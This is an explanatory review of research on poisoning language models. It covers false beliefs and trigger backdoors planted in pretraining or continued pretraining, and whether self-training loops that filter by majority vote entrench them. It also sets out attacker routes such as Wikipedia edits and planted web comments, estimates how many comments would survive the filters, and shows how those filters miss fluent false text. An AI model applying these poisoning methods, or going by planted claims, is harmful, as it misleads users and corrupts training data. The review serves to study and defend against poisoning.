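# Planted false beliefs in language models that filter and train on their own outputs

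## What it means to plant a belief and let a model filter its own training data

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. What a model can state about the world comes largely from the text in its training data, much of which comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning* means putting chosen text into training data to change what a model says or does.

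Developers also train models on text that models wrote. In *self-training*, that text comes from the model itself or an earlier version of it. Some of these outputs are bad, so they need to be filtered, and increasingly the model does the filtering. *Self-filtering* means selecting training data by the model's own judgement, which can be its confidence, its ratings, or the agreement among several of its answers. If poisoning has already planted a false belief in a model, training on data the model selects might remove the belief, leave it unchanged, or strengthen it. A related question is how much a check from outside the model would help.

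### Where planted text gets in

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete pipeline, with all its data. Its base models train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the models can handle.

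*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. In the Olmo pipeline, the model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some of the example answers are synthetic, so training on text written by models is already common. For the larger Olmo model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. In *continued pretraining*, a developer returns to the first objective and trains a finished model on new documents to update it or adapt it to a new field.

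An attacker will usually find the pretraining corpus easier to reach than the post-training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that companies often check and curate post-training data by hand, but nobody can read the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. They cite a conservative estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia by making edits just before the regular snapshots used in training sets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes another route in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

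Filtering has limited benefit. NIST warns that poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult to find. According to *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026), this is partly because existing filters look for overt problems such as spam and toxic language. They can therefore miss a calm, well-written sentence with one wrong number.

### Planted beliefs and backdoors

Poisoning can plant backdoors or false beliefs in a model. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Zhang and colleagues describe backdoors that make a model answer with gibberish or repeat the private instructions it received. A *planted belief* is a false claim that poisoned training text has made a model more likely to state than the true one, and it needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues' examples include a model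 that always recommends HP printers over Epson ones and one that states that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

A backdoor harms someone only when the trigger reaches the model, and a tester who does not know the trigger may never see anything wrong. A planted belief affects every user who asks about the subject, and anyone who asks the right question and knows the right answer can catch it. It can still go unnoticed because the claim is plausible and few people would think to check.

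NIST distinguishes backdoor poisoning from *targeted poisoning*, which changes a model's behaviour on particular queries, but it doesn't separate them strictly by whether they use a trigger. One of its examples of targeted poisoning is a query containing a trigger word. Whether an attack uses a trigger is a clearer test, because it determines whether the planted content will appear when a model answers ordinary questions.

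### What "belief" means

Talk of a program's beliefs can sound like a claim about minds. The experiments on poisoning need something much thinner. Churina and colleagues define beliefs as "learned preferences between competing factual alternatives" and add that language models lack cognition in the human sense. The preference is a number that anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute. Take a question $x$, a true answer $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$, and subtract:

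$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, computed by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens in turn. The result is positive when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and negative when the false answer is more probable. If poisoned text caused a negative result, the model has a planted belief.

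Copper melts at about 1,085 °C. Suppose someone wants models to say 1,185 °C instead. Here, a model believes the false figure if it assigns a higher probability to the answer "1,185" than to "1,085". This definition leaves open whether the model understands copper or holds anything to be true.

The sign of the number doesn't show how strong or stable the preference is, though. A model that leans very slightly toward 1,185 and one that hardly ever produces anything else both count as believing it, even though their sampled answers would look very different. The preference may also flip when someone rewords the question. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) require more than a preference before they call a belief deep. Among other things, the model must keep using the claim in related tasks and maintain it when challenged. These criteria are measurable too, and using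 them doesn't require a position on whether machines have minds.

### From choosing an answer to choosing training data

At each step of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can take the most likely token every time, which is *greedy decoding*, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is *sampling*. Sampling may give different answers to the same question.

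Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this variation in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompt a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, sample many such chains of reasoning, and take the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, it subtracts 20 from 60, leaves out the last 15 miles and answers 40. Two sampled chains reach the correct answer, 25, by different routes.

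*Self-consistency* is this agreement among several answers that one model gives to the same question. The method rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. This is quite plausible for arithmetic, where there are many possible mistakes and they lead to different answers. In its original form, the method doesn't change the model. It picks an answer by vote at *inference time*, when the model is in use, and it needs questions whose answers a program can compare, such as a number or a yes or no. But in their conclusion, Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the same vote could produce data for training the model.

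Seven months later Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, did this. One round of their loop goes as follows.

1. They collect questions without answers. The model can also write new questions itself, after seeing a few existing ones.
2. The model answers each question 32 times, with its reasoning written out.
3. A program counts the final answers. The most frequent one becomes a *pseudo-label*, meaning an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The program keeps every chain of reasoning that ends in the pseudo-label and throws the rest away.
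4. They train the model on what is left. Each surviving chain appears in four formats, so a single question can yield up to 128 training examples.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses and tips 20 per cent. Two of three sampled answers give $108. The third omits the appetizer, gives $96 and is discarded. This selection uses no answer key, and Huang and colleagues say that the chosen answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". The retrained model can then answer the next batch of questions, which makes the process a loop.

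Later methods repeat the cycle of filtering and training faster. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority answer as a reward in reinforcement learning. Each sampled answer scores 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise, and training makes the matching answers more likely. The updated model then supplies the answers for the next vote, so the standard used to correct the model changes as the model changes.

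Instead of counting votes, a developer can have the model grade each piece of text and keep whatever scores well. A vote on final answers does not check the reasoning behind them. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the question is whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. A sampled chain of reasoning correctly answers no, but it relies on two population figures that they note are not exactly right. This hardly matters at inference time, when the reader wants only the answer, but if the chains that survive the vote become training text, the model also trains on the wrong figures.

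### Why agreement measures stability

Forty samples from one model all reflect what that model learned, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among forty independent sources. Repeated sampling exposes guesses, because they vary from one sample to the next, but it doesn't expose a false belief the model has learned, because the model gives the same answer each time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, make this distinction for errors in general. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, purely by chance. They call such arbitrary errors *confabulations* and detect them by measuring how much the meaning of the answers varies from sample to sample. They distinguish these from cases in which a model is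 consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data, where they say their method does not help. A successfully planted belief is one of those cases, because the attacker set out to give the errors a common cause.

Self-consistency relies on the hypothesis that wrong answers scatter, and poisoning breaks it by making them agree. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish majorities that are wrong because a small sample was unlucky from those that are wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Drawing more samples corrects for bad luck, but it makes a majority of the second kind more stable. They argue that a decisive wrong majority can look just as reliable as a decisive right one, and that in general nobody can tell them apart without outside supervision. If training then rewards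 the majority, the error can reinforce itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a false but popular answer that earns the reward and so takes a larger share of the next vote.

Outside supervision requires an *independent reference*, a way of judging correctness whose errors do not come from the model being trained or from the same poisoned data. A thermometer in a furnace would be an independent reference for copper's melting point, but a second language model might not be if it learned from the same web pages.

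### Five conditions for survival

The attacker might publish several hundred web pages, including supplier catalogues, hobbyists' forum posts and lecture notes, that give copper's melting point as 1,185 °C. The claim has to meet five conditions to reach a later model's training data through the loop.

The model has to learn the false figure well enough that it is the likelier answer after training, even though the corpus also contains correct pages about copper. Copying the same text may not be enough, because developers commonly remove duplicate documents (the Olmo pipeline does so across its whole corpus), so the attacker has a reason to vary the wording.

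The claim must then survive post-training. Most post-training examples concern how to answer, and perhaps none mentions copper. But a correct worked problem in metallurgy could undo the planted belief, as could a more general shift in how the model responds. A model that learned to produce a figure when continuing a forum thread may give a different one as an assistant.

The model must also judge the claim true. A model might give 1,185 when answering a question but mark it as an error when grading a statement, perhaps because the figure conflicts with other things it has learned about furnaces and alloys. This judgement determines whether the claim stays in the training data when a loop filters by the model's ratings. A loop that filters by vote has no separate grading step and instead uses how often the model gives each answer.

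Next, the claim has to appear in the generated data. If no question involves copper, the loop neither reinforces nor corrects the belief, which stays as it was unless training on other subjects changes it. The data can also reflect the belief without stating it. If a model with the planted belief is asked whether a furnace that reaches 1,100 °C can melt copper, it should say no, and that answer may enter the training set without any mention of a melting point. This condition is harder to meet for backdoors, because ordinary questions do not contain the trigger.

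Finally, the selection rule has to keep the false figure. A majority vote removes it when only a few of the 32 answers give 1,185, so self-filtering does some cleaning in that case, but when most of them give 1,185, the vote removes the correct answers instead. An independent reference would reject the false figure in either case, if it covers melting points.

Experiments test these conditions one or two at a time. They use different models, claims and planting methods, so multiplying their success rates would not give the probability that a claim like the one about copper would meet all the conditions.

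## False comparisons planted in pretraining and tested after alignment

Testing whether a planted claim lasts from pretraining into the finished assistant requires training a model from scratch on poisoned text and then post-training it, which is expensive. Until October 2024, researchers instead poisoned later stages of training or finetuned finished models on poisoned text as a stand-in for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison the pretraining data itself and then test the models after alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and safe. Their experiment tests whether a model learns a false claim and whether it still prefers that claim as an assistant, but the poisoned models play no part in writing or selecting training data.

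### The October 2024 experiment

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design and has no access to post-training. They used the code and data of OLMo, the family of open models that includes Olmo 3, to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens. The attacker supplied 0.1 per cent of them, or 100 million, in documents scattered at random through the corpus.

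Post-training consisted of supervised finetuning on example answers meant to make the models helpful and safe, then direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers. Both steps followed a standard recipe and did not target the planted claims.

For the belief attack, they drew up 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. They picked the favoured product at random, for example Citroen over Renault and Netflix over Amazon Prime Video. In the factual comparisons they always favoured the false answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, Europe is larger than Africa, or a hippopotamus weighs more than an elephant. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 50 questions about each pair and, for each question, one answer that agreed with the planted choice and one that contradicted it. Forty of the questions, with their planted answers, became poisoned documents,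 and the other ten were used for testing.

The poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts in the formats of five existing chatbots, all different from the format the OLMo models would use after post-training. The poisoning could therefore succeed only if the claim carried over to new wording and a new chat format.

Zhang and colleagues tested a model by giving it a held-out question and comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two prepared answers. The attack succeeded if the model gave the planted answer the higher probability. For the factual pairs, this means checking the sign of $\Delta LL$. The product pairs have no true answer, so for them the test measures a planted preference rather than a false belief in the strict sense.

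The test compares two prepared answers, which doesn't show what a model would write on its own, but the paper also includes some freely generated answers. One, from a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model after both steps of post-training, was that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with areas of 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. The real figures are roughly 269,000 and 164,000.

### How large the effect was

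Poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models of the same size, for both products and facts, even after preference optimisation. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, which is a fairly weak standard. Their bar chart shows the increases without printed values, on an axis that ends at 25 percentage points, so the increase was about 25 points at most. With ten test questions for each of 50 pairs, that would be a net change on 125 of 500 questions. This is a real shift, but the models were still far from giving the planted answer every time the subject came up.

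Zhang and colleagues were right to subtract the clean models' scores, because these models were weak and would have got many comparisons wrong without any poison. The models had seen about 5 per cent of a full OLMo training run. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51 per cent over eight benchmarks, against 63 per cent for the fully trained version, and scored 25 per cent, against 37, on a set of harder science questions. The researchers consider the gap small enough for their models to serve as reasonable approximations.

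That may be less true for facts than for the other attacks, because a model that has barely learned which mountain is taller has no firm belief for the poison to overturn. A full run would contain many more correct statements about Everest, but at a constant poisoning rate it would also contain many more false ones, and this experiment doesn't show which would have the larger effect.

The hundred pairs yielded 4,000 distinct poisoned questions, which filled 100 million tokens, or 25,000 tokens per question. A 100-token transcript would therefore have appeared about 250 times. An attacker on the open web would probably need far more variety to get past deduplication. If the pairs shared these tokens equally, each pair made up about 0.001 per cent of the corpus.

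### Gibberish, leaked prompts and a failed jailbreak

Three backdoor attacks used the same 0.1 per cent poisoning budget, each in its own set of models. In one, a trigger made the model answer with random characters. This worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts after post-training, and without the trigger the models were indistinguishable from clean ones. In another, a trigger made the model repeat its prompt. Poisoned models above 1 billion parameters leaked more of the prompt than clean models did under a handcrafted attack.

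The last trigger was meant to *jailbreak* the model, making it comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones. In October 2024 Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor, whereas backdoors had survived it in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Their 2025 conference version dropped that explanation. The models had never reliably learned to comply, even before safety training, so the failed jailbreak is not evidence that post-training removes what was planted during pretraining.

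The often-quoted threshold of 0.001 per cent comes from the gibberish attack alone. Because pretraining is expensive, Zhang and colleagues reran only their most potent attack at lower and lower rates, and it clearly persisted at 0.001 per cent of tokens. They tested beliefs only at 0.1 per cent. The threshold for beliefs is probably different, since a trigger is a string that hardly occurs anywhere else in the corpus, while every page that gets Everest right contradicts the claim about Mont Blanc.

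### A later test with weaker results

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (July 2026) tested planted preferences at lower rates. They took three of the product pairs (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna) and wrote 60 questions and answers for each by hand, 40 to use as poison and 20 for testing. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with one product pair per model. They then used supervised finetuning on chat and safety data, without preference optimisation.

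Clean models chose the favoured brand slightly more than half the time. The table gives the increase over that baseline, in percentage points, when the poison was formatted as a chat transcript.

| Model size | 0.001% poison, before finetuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before finetuning | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
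| 260M | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before finetuning, the attack worked even at a poisoning rate of 0.001 per cent, at least in the larger models. Finetuning then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, about 40 per cent of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in the two largest. With only 20 test questions per pair, the remaining shift in those two is hard to distinguish from noise. The version of the poison closest to an ordinary web comment had no "User" or "Assistant" labels. It moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before finetuning and by −0.3 points after it.

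This is somewhat at odds with the 2024 result. In the later study, all of a model's poison, at 0.1 per cent, concerned a single product pair. That was perhaps a hundred times the share that one pair had in 2024, yet almost none of the effect was left after finetuning. The two teams used different finetuning data and different lengths of pretraining, and neither varied the finetuning data to measure its effect. Both sets of results support the claim that poison shifts a model during pretraining, but how much of the shift reaches the assistant seems to depend on details that nobody has identified. The only evidence on whether false facts, as opposed to brand preferences, survive post-training still comes from Zhang and colleagues, because Graf and colleagues tested no factual pairs.

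### Whether false text reaches a real corpus

In both experiments the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get it there through the web. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data through Wikipedia alone. If an attacker can alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, and Wikipedia makes up 4.3 per cent of OLMo's pretraining data, then they can tamper with about 0.27 per cent of that data.

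That conclusion depends heavily on the 4.3 per cent figure. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 per cent of documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Its share of tokens may differ, but Wikipedia articles would have to be about 64 times as long as the average document for that share to reach 4.3 per cent. Altering 6.5 per cent of the Wikipedia documents would poison roughly 0.004 per cent of the documents in the corpus.

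Graf and colleagues looked instead at public comment sections, where an attacker can add text to other people's pages with automated tools. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment planted on a web page ends up in a training corpus. It multiplies the chances of getting through three stages:

$$P(\text{include}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{filtering}} \approx 0.0013$$

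For the first stage, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most pretraining text, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They replaced existing comments in the saved pages with poisoned questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the pages through software that extracts plain text from web pages, which kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

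Then they applied the Dolma 3 filters. Rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses let 28.8 per cent of the pages through. English-language checks kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of what was left. The overall result is 0.13 per cent, although their introduction gives 0.15 per cent.

The 0.13 per cent figure is the chance for a page picked at random, and most pages have no comment section. An attacker would skip those pages, and about 4 per cent of the comments they managed to post would survive. Graf and colleagues aim for 250 surviving documents because Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed for a backdoor does not grow with model size. Reaching 250 would take attempts on about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300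 posted comments.

Posting comments might be harder than this suggests. In Graf and colleagues' breakdown, only about 23 per cent of pages with comments accept them from people without an account. They also acknowledge that some sites may have bot defences that a saved page does not show.

Planting a belief may also take far more than 250 documents. How many more depends on whether the effect is driven by the amount of poison or by its share of the corpus. The results before finetuning suggest that the amount matters more. The 65-million-parameter model with a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent and the 709-million-parameter model with a rate of 0.001 per cent were both trained on about 270,000 tokens of poison, and their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points.

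If the effect depends on the number of planted tokens, half a million should be enough to shift a model by about 11 points before finetuning, as they did at 1.3 billion parameters. That is around 10,000 surviving comments, or 260,000 posted ones. If it depends on their share of the training data, reaching 0.001 per cent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 30 million posted comments. The share may well matter more for a false fact than for the brand preferences tested, because a false fact has a correct answer that can appear throughout the rest of the corpus.

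Advertising fails as a route for planting text in Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and this crawler doesn't run them.

### What the filters catch

Zhang and colleagues argue that false claims would get past most filters, since they are written in normal English and have none of the stray markup that filters look for, but they did not test this. Graf and colleagues in effect did, using the Dolma 3 filters. These removed 94.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments and 92.8 per cent of the same kind of pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. An attacker therefore has to post more to make up for the losses, but the filters barely change the proportion of false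 comments to honest ones.

One of their test comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The quality classifier gave the page a score of about 0.003, well above the threshold of 0.00001 for that type of page. Removing duplicate documents did not affect whether comments survived either, presumably because each comment sits on a different page and the full pages are not duplicates. If the attacker works through comments, the repetition in the 2024 experiment is somewhat less artificial than it looks.

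Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. This removes most backdoor poison, but a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence even when the sentence is false. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, the gibberish attack survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, the prompt-repeating attack in 1 per cent, and claims that one product is better than another in 65.3 per cent.

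Some filters do catch poisoned text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) built text that teaches a model a secret response without containing that response. They ran a quality classifier from NVIDIA on the poisoned samples, and it rated all of them low quality. They also suggest filtering by perplexity, a measure of how badly another model predicts the text, but they give no figure for ordinary text to compare with. However, their samples are strings of unrelated words and word fragments, which an optimisation program chose for their effect on training, and anyone who looked at one would reject it. Catching these strings doesn't show that a classifier would catch a grammatical false sentence about Mont Blanc.

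*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much curation depends on the form of a text. It studied tools that opponents of AI have already deployed against web crawlers. One such tool, the *tarpit*, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4 per cent of tarpit text survived curation as it stood, but 91.9 per cent did when the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. Another tool, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of its code samples, yet a public pipeline for curating code passed 93.6 per cent of the samples, compared with 95 per cent of real code from GitHub.

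These tools mostly aim to waste crawlers' time or degrade models in general. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a dataset that developers can download and use for pretraining. They did not test whether any model learned a particular false claim from these tools.

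## False statements added in continued pretraining and then corrected

Continued pretraining is another way for false claims to enter a model. It is also an obvious way to correct them, by training the model on the true versions. Two teams have planted false facts during continued pretraining, and one of them then corrected the facts and examined what remained. Neither team trained a model on text that the model had written or selected, so the results concern how a claim enters a model and how well it survives later training on true text.

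### Overwriting facts a model already has

Churina and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and plausible false versions of 52 well-known facts. In the false versions, the capital of France was Marseille, the atomic number of gold was 78 instead of 79, and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The training corpus contained only these true and false statements, expressed in many wordings and styles, from forum posts to encyclopedia entries. The researchers varied the share of false statements, called the *poison ratio*.

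At a ratio of 10 per cent, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27–33 per cent at a ratio of 50 per cent, and to more than 55 per cent at ratios of 90 and 100 per cent. The abstract reports over 55 per cent for the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent, but the detailed results support that figure only at 90 and 100 per cent. The share of ambiguous answers hardly changed, so the false answers mostly replaced true ones.

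The project's claims have also changed. In a 2025 abstract, Churina and colleagues wrote that beliefs flip after minimal exposure and listed a test of whether clean data reverses the flips. The February 2026 version reports no such test, and its results at the 10 per cent ratio don't suggest that minimal exposure is enough to flip beliefs about most facts.

A model's preference stayed the same over many saved checkpoints and then flipped abruptly. In the fully poisoned runs, this happened after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 100,000 tokens. The flips may look abrupt partly because of how preference was measured. A test that records only which answer is ahead can't show a steady drift until the other answer takes the lead.

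Churina and colleagues also examined where in the network false answers overtake true ones. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the *logit lens* technique shows which answer each layer would give if it were the last. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answers took over mainly in layers 25 to 36. For example, one heavily poisoned model still favoured the cheetah as the fastest animal at layer 26 but finally chose the tiger. At the 10 per cent ratio, however, the preference for true answers was also clearest in the late layers, so perhaps these are simply the layers where the model settles on any answer.

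To test whether the flips were reversible, the team copied the internal state of a clean model into one layer of a poisoned model while it processed a question. This *patching* restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. Patching requires a clean copy of the model and doesn't change the poisoned weights, so it helps to locate the damage but doesn't repair it.

When a model is trained on its own text, the explanations matter as much as the answers. Early in training, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model explained that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". That sentence would give a later model both the false claim and an argument for it. With more training, the false answers remained but the explanations stopped making sense. For example, when asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France, one model wrote a post asking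 for travel tips.

Churina and colleagues also attribute a fall in commonsense reasoning to the poison, but their control run makes this doubtful for the 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score on the HellaSwag commonsense test fell by 0.12 to 0.16 after poisoned training, and by 0.15 to 0.17 in the later stages of an equally long run without poison. Long training on a narrow corpus can lower the score by itself, so a poisoning experiment needs a control model given the same training without the poison.

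### Guess the Capital

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a clean control for each poisoned model, using a matching corpus in the same order and the same random seed. The added statements named a false capital in the poisoned model's corpus ("The capital of France is Berlin") and the true capital in the clean model's. For the two smallest models, they also trained a second clean version with a different seed to measure how much two clean models differ from each other.

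They then measured whether the false capital affected decisions, using a game called Guess the Capital. A board holds eight city cards, including the true capital and the planted one. A simple program, the Investigator, has to pick the country's capital by asking the trained model seven questions. Each question lists four of the cities and asks whether the capital is among them. The model gets no other information about the board, and its training contained no examples of the game.

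The following invented board obeys their rules. The country is France, and Berlin is the planted capital.

| Question | Cities named | Answer if Paris | Answer if Berlin | Answer if Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris, Madrid, Tokyo, Rome | yes | no | no |
| 2 | Berlin, Madrid, Cairo, Rome | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | Paris, Berlin, Tokyo, Cairo | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | Lima, Tokyo, Cairo, Rome | no | no | yes |
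| 5 | Paris, Madrid, Lima, Cairo | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | Berlin, Madrid, Lima, Tokyo | no | yes | no |
| 7 | Paris, Berlin, Lima, Rome | yes | yes | no |

The eighth city, Oslo, is in none of the questions, so seven "no" answers would indicate Oslo. The Investigator picks the city whose expected answers differ least from the answers it receives. The expected answers for any two cities differ on exactly four questions, so a single wrong answer never changes the pick.

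Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 have different answers for Paris and Berlin. If the model gives the Berlin answer to three of them and is otherwise right, the Investigator picks Berlin. If it gives the Berlin answer only to questions 1 and 2, then Paris, Berlin and Cairo tie with two mismatches each, and the program breaks the tie by how strongly the model favoured each answer. If the model also gets question 4 wrong, the Investigator picks Cairo, even though nobody planted that answer.

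The model doesn't have to write "yes" or "no". For a group of cities $S$, Tian and Rizoiu compute how far it favours the word "true" over "false":

$$\ell(S) = \log p(\text{true} \mid S) - \log p(\text{false} \mid S)$$

They count a yes if this number is at least as large for the four named cities as for the other four, so a general bias toward one of the two words cancels out.

They tested eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. They added 1,000 statements for each targeted country. When they compared the probabilities of the two capitals directly, the poisoned models gave the false one a higher probability in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. In the game, the Investigator picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the matched clean ones. The largest increase was with Qwen2.5-0.5B,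 from 6.9 to 21.3 per cent of boards. Qwen3.5-9B gave the false capital a higher probability in 99.6 per cent of direct comparisons, yet its answers led to the true card on 96.1 per cent of boards.

A direct comparison counts the slightest lead as a full success for the attacker, while the game corrects some errors. This difference in scale doesn't explain most of the gap between the two measures. The smallest Qwen model still chose the false capital 94.5 per cent of the time when choosing among all eight cities. On a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side on only 42.4 per cent of boards, against 27 to 29 per cent for clean models. Most of the effect disappeared when the task changed from naming a capital to judging whether it belonged to a group.

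In a side experiment with a similar result, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the false capital on all 55 prompts but rejected all 11 of the false statements when asked to verify them. This is at best weak evidence that a loop filtering by ratings might remove a claim that a loop filtering by vote would keep, because the run had no matched control and trained the model only on the answer words.

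Poisoning also caused errors with no obvious link to the planted capital. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell from 88.1 per cent with truthful training to 61.7 per cent with false training, but choosing the false capital accounts for only 10.3 points of the drop. Some of the other errors could come from mixing answers that fit Paris with answers that fit Berlin, as with the Cairo pick above. In an earlier Gemma run with fewer false statements, accuracy also fell on questions that put both capitals in the same group, which suggests that the model became worse at the task more generally.

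### Correct answers and changed decisions

Tian and Rizoiu also used 500 added statements per country instead of 1,000, with 33 combinations of country and training run at each of two model sizes. In 15 of them, the poisoned model still preferred the true capital on the direct test. These 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model's pick changed from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the larger model. Between two clean models, the same facts produced about 3 such changes at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

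With the disagreement between clean models subtracted, the smaller model's picks moved to the false capital on 6.1 per cent of boards for facts that passed and 6.6 per cent for facts that failed. So in this model, the decisions changed by almost the same amount whether or not the fact had passed.

The size of the preference helps to explain why. In the smaller model, the true capital's lead fell from 18.4 to 0.15 nats per token on the passing facts (a nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability) and from 16.4 to −0.30 on the failing facts. The lead fell by nearly the same amount in both groups and happened to end on opposite sides of zero. A tester who recorded the size of the lead would notice this, but could not use it to predict the decisions, because the correlation between the lead and the change in decisions ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across settings and runs.

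### What correction restores

The mildest remedy is to stop the false statements and keep training. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned Qwen models for another 2,048 updates on geography statements that left out the targeted countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 of 165 to 146. Clean text that leaves out the targeted countries therefore doesn't remove a planted fact, at least over this length of training.

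Training on the true statements worked much better, at least on direct questions. In the main correction experiment, false statements giving each targeted country another's capital had replaced every true statement about those countries. After 2,048 updates on true statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of comparisons. In the game, however, it led to the true card on 10.8 per cent of boards, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected from random picks. Clean models that received the same correction reached 88.4 per cent.

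To separate the effect of correction from that of extra training, they compared it with an equal amount of background training, or replay. With $G$ for accuracy in the game, $P$ for a poisoned starting point and $A$ for a clean one, they computed:

$$\Delta_{\text{corr}} = (G_P^{\text{corr}} - G_P^{\text{replay}}) - (G_A^{\text{corr}} - G_A^{\text{replay}})$$

The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points, so correction was far more damaging to models with a history of poisoning.

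Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. The final scores support this, but the conclusion omits that most of the decisions were right before the correction. The poisoned models had reached 81.1 to 93.5 per cent accuracy in the game while they still preferred the false capitals, and their accuracy fell sharply as the correction restored the true ones.

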